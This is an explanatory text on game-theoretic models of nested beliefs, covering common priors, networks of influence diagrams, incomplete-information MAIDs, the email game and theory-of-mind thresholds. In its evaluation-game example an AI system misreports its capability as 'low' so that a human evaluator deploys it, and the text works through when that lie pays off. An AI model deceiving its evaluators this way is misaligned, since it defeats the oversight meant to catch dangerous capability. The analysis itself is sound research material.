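This reply seems adequate when we want to predict or change what an agent does. If a drone heading into a storm would turn back on seeing it, we can stop the drone by showing it the storm, whatever its internal states are. But nobody can test every intervention. The unsure drone and the one that had seen a storm were functionally alike until they could check the weather. So someone who attributes a belief after a few tests is also predicting how the agent would behave in tests they did not run.

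## Beliefs about beliefs in models of games

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has one graph and one set of probabilities. Anyone who uses it assumes that all the players know both, that they all know the others know both, and so on. This made the Prisoner's Dilemma with a changed prison sentence awkward to analyse, because the model could not represent what Alice thought Bob had heard about the change.

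Under the new rule, defecting does not lengthen Alice's sentence if Bob cooperates, and it shortens her sentence by three years if he defects. She can therefore reasonably cooperate only if she is certain that he has heard about the rule. A model of her reasoning has to include both what she believes about the game and what she thinks Bob believes about it.

### Types and the common prior

In papers from 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to describe such situations with ordinary game theory. He gave each player a *type*, which encodes the player's private information about payoffs and beliefs. Chance picks everyone's type at the start, and each player sees only their own. Uncertainty about what game another player thinks they are playing then becomes uncertainty about that player's type, which is simpler and resembles not having seen an opponent's cards.

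Harsanyi also assumed a *common prior*, which is a single probability distribution over all combinations of types that every player knows. A player's beliefs are this distribution, updated on the player's own type. For example, suppose the drone's controller is either honest or paid to say "clear" in all weather, and the drone may have received a tip that the controller is dishonest:

| | Drone has no tip | Drone has a tip |
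|---|---|---|
| Honest controller | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Paid controller | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A drone with a tip assigns probability 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 to the controller being paid, and a drone without one assigns 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. A paid controller assigns probability 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 to the drone having a tip. The drone can calculate this too, so the four numbers also determine every belief about a belief. With the earlier payoffs (2 for flying north in clear weather, −4 for flying north in a storm, 1 for flying south) and storms half the time, a drone that hears "clear" flies north if it has no tip and south if it has one.

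In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each type of each player has a policy that is a best response given that type's beliefs about the others.

The common prior is a strong assumption. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2014; first appeared in 2008) point out that players who share a prior can hold different beliefs only if they have observed different things. Players can still be misled, but they can't be certain of something false as long as the prior gives the actual situation some probability, because updating on a true observation never reduces that probability to zero. The assumption therefore works much like the reflexivity of K in the logic of knowledge.

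### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer represent each mental model as a separate MAID, called a block, and connect the blocks in a network. Inside a block, a chance variable called a Mod node gives the probability that one player assigns to each block another player might be using to make a decision. Links between blocks can form a loop, which represents endless reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think".

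Their clearest example is rock-paper-scissors. Alice and Bob both have a program that predicts Alice's next move from past rounds. Suppose it predicts rock:

| Player and block | What the player assumes about the other | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, "automaton" | nothing; she follows the prediction | rock |
| Bob, B1 | Alice is an automaton | paper |
| Alice, A1 | Bob is using B1 | scissors |
| Bob, B2 | Alice is using A1 | rock |
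| Alice, A2 | Bob is using B2 | paper |

One more round for each player would bring Alice back to rock, so three blocks for Alice cover everything she might do without further nesting. Because her choices repeat, Bob can't tell from her moves whether she is following the prediction blindly or thinking two levels beyond A1.

Gal and Pfeffer built a program that plays as Bob and learns during a match which Alice it is facing. They tested it against the top ten programs from an earlier competition, with ten matches of 3,000 rounds each, and it won every match. The comparison was not entirely fair. Iocaine Powder, which had won the competition, normally switched to random play when losing, and the researchers turned this off because it would have hidden the reasoning they wanted to model. They also limited the contestants to the last 100 rounds of history, although their own program used only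 four. The result is good evidence that modelling an opponent's reasoning can help a program win, but not that this program would have won the original competition.

Equilibrium play, by contrast, finished in the middle of the original competition. A player who picks among the three moves with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone, including opponents who are easy to beat.

The networks also separate what a player should do from what the player will do, because a player's Mod node can refer to the player's own decision. For example, a baseball manager can plan the first pitch to allow for a 30% chance that he will give in to social pressure on the second.

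### Whether the networks need a common prior

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) presents a more recent framework that drops the common prior. The paper describes networks of influence diagrams as assuming a common prior, but the original paper on these networks says they do not, and one of its examples shows that they don't need one.

Alice and Bob now manage baseball teams. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, and Bob can order a "pitch out", which makes it more likely that his team will catch the runner. Bob is certain that the runner is slow. He thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice is certain the runner is fast.

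No common prior could produce these beliefs. Bob assigns probability 0.8 to a situation in which the runner is slow but Alice is certain that the runner is fast. If a common prior gave this situation any probability, Alice could not rule it out, so she could not be certain that the runner was fast. The network can represent these beliefs by giving a second block a different probability for the runner's speed. Bob's Mod node refers to that block with probability 0.8.

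Gal and Pfeffer's printed solution to this example, in which Bob does not pitch out, seems to be wrong, though this doesn't affect what the network can represent. When Alice's team is leading and she tries to steal, a pitch out catches a slow runner 80% of the time, which is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 110 = 26 to Bob. Without a pitch out, his team catches the runner 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 110 = 4. If Alice doesn't try to steal, Bob loses 10 by pitching out. Since he expects a steal with probability 0.8, pitching out is worth 18.8 and not pitching out is worth 3.2, so he should pitch out.

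Gal and Pfeffer also show how to turn any network into one large MAID, even though a MAID assumes shared beliefs. They give each player separate copies of variables, such as "whether the runner is out, according to Bob". The resulting diagram can be solved, but it doesn't mark which variables describe the world and which describe a player's beliefs about it.

### Models that contain beliefs about models

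Foxabbott and colleagues put the beliefs inside the models. An *incomplete-information MAID* (II-MAID) consists of a set of players, a set **S** of subjective models, and one member of **S** that is the true model, S*. Each subjective model S contains:

- an ordinary MAID, and
- for each player i, a probability distribution P_i^S over the models in **S**.

P_i^S(S′) is the probability that player i assigns to model S′ when S is true. Because S′ includes everyone's beliefs over **S**, a belief about a model is also a belief about other players' beliefs.

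The distributions have to meet a *coherence condition*:

P_i^S({S′ : P_i^{S′} = P_i^S}) = 1 for every player i and every model S.

A player gives probability only to models in which they have the beliefs they actually have, so they can be wrong about anything except their own beliefs. Without this condition, Alice could be certain of one game while giving a 70% chance to a model in which she is certain of another.

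Their example is a human who is evaluating an AI system. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows its capability and reports either "high" or "low", and then the human decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing whether the AI is honest, but the AI thinks it is a test for dangerous capabilities:

| | True model | AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | capability and report | report only |
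| Deployment is worth 1 to the human if | the report is true | capability is low |
| Deployment is worth −5 to the human if | the report is false | capability is high |
| The human is certain of | the true model | the AI's model |
| The AI is certain of | the AI's model | the AI's model |

In both models, the human receives 0 for not deploying the AI, and the AI receives 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

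The last two rows encode beliefs of every depth, including what the human thinks the AI thinks the human thinks. In the true model, the human is certain of the true model and the AI is certain of the AI's model. In the AI's model, the human is also certain of the AI's model. So the human knows that the AI thinks the human can't see its capability. Working out a deeper belief takes more steps between the same two models. The arrows in the story of Sally and Anne worked the same way, but here they have probabilities and lead to whole games.

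The AI acts on a mistaken model of the situation. If it always reports "low", then in its model the human learns nothing from the report, and deployment is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is better than 0. The AI therefore expects the human to deploy it every time.

In fact, the human can see the AI's capability. When the capability is low, the report is true and the human deploys the AI. When it is high, the human catches the lie and refuses. The AI therefore averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human averages 0.9, whereas honest reports would have earned each of them 1. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game taken separately, because the AI acts as if the human couldn't see its capability.

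These beliefs can't come from a useful common prior. A common prior p would have to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) × p(S) for every player i and every model S′.

The AI gives the true model no probability, so its equation makes p(true model) equal to 0. The only solution puts all the probability on the AI's model, and updating from there could never make the human certain of the true one. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs, which means roughly that beliefs picked at random would almost never fit a common prior. But real beliefs aren't picked at random. For example, card players who know the deck and the rules have a common prior because of how the game works.

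### Why an equilibrium may predict very little

Game theorists often represent a game as a tree, called an extensive-form game, with a branch for each possible move and a record of which points a player can't tell apart. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to a version of these games with incomplete information and no common prior. Each MAID becomes a tree, the beliefs carry over, and each player expects the same utility from matching policies in the two models.

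The equivalence makes it possible to prove that a Nash equilibrium always exists if the set of models and the values of the variables are finite and players remember their earlier moves and observations. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response according to that player's own beliefs. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) proves under broad conditions that Bayesian equilibria exist even when players' beliefs contradict each other.

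Foxabbott and colleagues object that their equilibrium, though it exists, may not be believable. A player's policy in an II-MAID has to cover situations in every model, including situations the player is certain are not real. The actual human is certain of the true model, so the human's policy could prescribe anything in the AI's model, even a random choice, without changing the human's expected utility.

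The AI, however, thinks its model is the real one. If the human in that model deploys at random regardless of the report, then all reports are equally good for the AI. Every reporting policy, including always reporting "low", always reporting "high" and telling the truth, is then a best response and part of some equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict what the AI will report. It also leaves the AI expecting, for no reason, that the human will behave irrationally.

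The objection is weaker against Bayesian equilibrium, which requires a best response from every type, including the human who exists only in the AI's beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues don't extend it to II-MAIDs, because it applies before the players' beliefs are settled and II-MAIDs represent only what happens afterwards. If we impose the requirement on their example anyway, it rules out the coin-tossing human, since deployment after an uninformative report is worth 0.4.

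Even so, there would be more than one answer. In the AI's model, the AI could always report "high", and the human could deploy on "high" and refuse on "low". Neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. The AI would expect the same payoff as before, but in the true model the human would deploy the AI only when its capability really was high, which is 10% of the time instead of 90%.

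### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution, which assumes that real agents have only finitely many levels of belief. A player at depth 0 treats everyone else's policy as fixed and so faces an ordinary decision with no strategic reasoning. A player at depth k has beliefs about models of depth k − 1 or lower, including at least one of depth k − 1.

To find the solution, start at the bottom. Work out the best policy there, replace that player's beliefs with the policy, and move up a level. The evaluation game takes three rounds:

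1. The AI thinks that the human expects honest reports. The human in the AI's model would then deploy on "low", which is worth 1, and refuse on "high", because deployment would be worth −5.
2. The AI expects this, so it always reports "low".
3. The real human expects the AI to report "low" every time, sees its actual capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

This gives a single, intuitive prediction, but the result depends on the starting point. If the AI instead thinks the human expects random reports, the human it imagines would learn nothing from a report and would deploy the AI regardless, so the AI would have no reason to prefer "low".

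The result can also depend on the number of rounds of reasoning. When the probability of high capability is 10%, two more rounds change nothing, because a human who expects the AI to report "low" every time still gains 0.4 on average by deploying. When the probability is 30%, the three rounds above still give the same answer. But if the AI reasons one step further and imagines a human who has realised that it always reports "low", that human expects 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 from deployment and refuses, so reporting "low" no longer helps the AI. This change occurs once the probability of high capability exceeds one-sixth.

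Foxabbott and colleagues seem to overstate their solution when they claim it respects common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, and so on. In their own example, the AI thinks the human sees it as reporting honestly by default, not as an agent pursuing its own interests. The assumption of rationality therefore holds only down to the bottom of the hierarchy.

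The method also requires players to be "open-minded", meaning that anything a player might observe must be possible in at least one model that the player takes seriously. If the AI were certain that it would face a written test and then found itself in an interview, it would have no model from which to calculate a response. Sally had the same problem when she opened the basket and found it empty.

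### Emails that are never enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a finite hierarchy of beliefs, even a deep one, can be a very bad approximation of an infinite one. In its example, two players have to coordinate, but only one of them is told directly which game they are playing. Even a great many levels of "I know that you know" are not enough for them to coordinate as they could with common knowledge.

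In a made-up example, Ann and Bob lead rescue crews that can reach a village only if both set out and the river is low. If they succeed, each receives 1. A crew that sets out alone, or when the river is high, loses 2, and a crew that stays at home receives 0. The river is low half the time, and only Ann can see it. If it is low, her computer automatically emails Bob's, and each computer confirms every email it receives. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost.

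1. If the river is high, Ann stays at home.
2. If Bob has received nothing, the odds are 100 to 1 that the river is high rather than that the first email got lost. He stays at home.
3. Suppose Ann has sent an email and received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. It is slightly more likely that Bob received nothing and is staying at home. Setting out is worth at most −0.51 to Ann, so she stays too.
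4. Suppose Bob has received one email, and nothing after his confirmation. By the same calculation, it is more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. Ann is then in the position described in step 3 and is staying at home. Bob stays too.

The same argument applies to any number of emails, so neither crew ever sets out. Every email that arrives adds a level of knowledge. Bob learns from the first that the river is low, Ann learns from the second that Bob knows, and Bob learns from the third that Ann knows he knows. When the river is low, the computers send 100 emails on average, counting the one that gets lost. The crews can have dozens of levels of knowledge about each other and still stay at home. If they both saw the low river and saw each other see it, they could set out together and receive 1 each.

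The plan fails because of the automatic confirmations, not simply because the crews lack common knowledge, even though the confirmations seem to make the crews better informed. If Ann's computer sends one email with no confirmations, and Bob sets out when he receives it, setting out is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 to Ann, and the plan works. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. With the numbers here, if the mediator emails each crew separately, a crew that receives the email can safely set out as long as fewer than a third of emails get lost.

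The result also depends on the payoffs. Step 3 works because a failed trip loses more than a successful one gains. If the loss were only 0.5, Ann could reasonably set out at roughly even odds. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the result survives more realistic timing of messages and can hold with more than two players.

Now suppose the crews reason to a finite depth, and Ann treats Bob as an automaton that sets out if it has received any email. She sets out once she has one confirmation, which she receives 98% of the time when the river is low. If Bob expects this, he waits for two emails, and if Ann expects him to do that, she waits for two confirmations. Each pair of rounds adds one email to what each crew requires. After 19 rounds of best response, Ann waits for ten confirmations and still sets out 82% of the time when the river is low.

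With infinite depth, she never sets out, but at any finite depth she does after enough emails, and the number required rises with the depth. Cutting off the hierarchy therefore changes the answer, and whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. The finite version looks more plausible as a prediction about people, since few would stay at home after ten confirmations, but it would be badly wrong as a guarantee that a protocol will work between perfect reasoners.

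### When modelling another mind is worth the cost

If depth matters this much, an agent needs some way to decide how far to go, or whether to start. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, offers a causal model of this decision. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. Gurney's agent starts to use it when

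λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ.

IA is how much the two agents' information differs, on a scale from 0 to 1. AT is how well the agent can find a solution without thinking about the other's mind, such as by calculating an equilibrium. RS is the agent's own sophistication divided by the sophistication it attributes to its opponent. The λs are weights, and θ is a threshold. The agent then decides whether to accept the result. It is more likely to accept if it is sophisticated and has clear signals, and less likely if the conflict is complex. It stops adding rounds of reasoning when it reaches the limit of its ability or when another round would take more effort than the expected benefit justifies.

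The model is a proposal unsupported by data or simulations, and parts of it are still inconsistent. Gurney says theory of mind is useful only when agents have different information, but the formula adds IA to the other terms, so the agent can start modelling even when IA is 0. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying might be more accurate. The ratio RS is meant to measure how badly the agent has misjudged its opponent, but it doesn't include the opponent's real sophistication. An agent that wrongly thinks its opponent is its equal has a ratio of 1, which Gurney treats as accurate.

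The basic idea still explains much about the games above. In the evaluation game, the human doesn't need to model the AI's mind, because the human can see both the capability and the report, and the best decision is the same whatever the AI believes. In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is easy to calculate, which in Gurney's formula is a reason *not* to model the opponent. But an agent that plays this solution only breaks even, while one that models its opponents can beat them. Whether an easy solution makes theory of mind unnecessary depends on whether the other player is using that solution.

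The stopping rule helps the rescue crews. Suppose Ann sees that the river is low and must choose how many confirmations to wait for, expecting Bob to wait for two emails. Waiting for two confirmations instead of one saves her a wasted trip in about 1% of cases, but makes her miss a successful one in about another 1%. Since a wasted trip has a payoff of −2 and a successful one has a payoff of 1, the extra wait gains her about 0.01 on average. If the effort of another round of reasoning outweighs that gain, she stops at one confirmation. The chain of reasoning that would keep both crews at home then never starts, so both can end up better off because reasoning takes a little effort.

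The rule fails where a better model is most needed. The AI in the evaluation loses 0.2 on average because its model of the human is wrong, so it could gain up to 0.2 from the right model. But the AI is certain of its own model, which predicts that it already receives the maximum payoff of 1. It expects to gain nothing from further thought, so it stops. An agent can only use its current beliefs to estimate the value of reconsidering them, so a confidently mistaken agent will estimate that value at zero.

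### Changing a belief from outside

Someone could correct the AI's mistake by telling it that the human can see its capability. In a causal model, this would be an intervention on a belief. Foxabbott and colleagues don't define such an intervention. Their only interventions set a player's decision rule, as part of computing recursive best responses.

The obvious definition of correcting the AI's belief would be to replace, in the true model, the AI's certainty in its own model with certainty in the true one. This correction is public because the human is certain of the true model, in which the AI now knows the truth, so the human knows that the AI knows it. The result is an ordinary MAID with shared beliefs.

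A private correction takes more work, because the human should go on thinking that the AI is mistaken. The old true model has to stay in the set as the content of the human's belief, and a new one has to be added for what is actually the case:

| Model | Can the human see the capability? | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| New true model | yes | old true model | new true model |
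| Old true model | yes | old true model | AI's model |
| AI's model | no | AI's model | AI's model |

All three models satisfy the coherence condition. After either correction, the AI reports honestly and the human always deploys it. But after the private correction, the human still expects a highly capable AI to report "low", and is surprised when it doesn't. If the human had to act before seeing the report, the two corrections could lead to different decisions.

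Under the obvious definition, an intervention that changes a model someone else believes in also changes that person's beliefs. Barbero and colleagues had the same problem with hidden changes. Event models avoid it by creating new worlds instead of editing old ones, and the table does the same by hand. Gal and Pfeffer's networks suggest another approach. A Mod node is a chance variable, so replacing its distribution would look like a soft intervention on one player's belief about another. However, Gal and Pfeffer don't give their arrows a causal meaning or define interventions.

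A general definition would have to specify which models to copy, who learns of the change, and who knows that others have learned of it. It would also have to let the players choose new policies afterwards, as in the staged interventions of *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. These pieces exist separately in event models, which describe who learns what, and causal games, which describe how players adapt.
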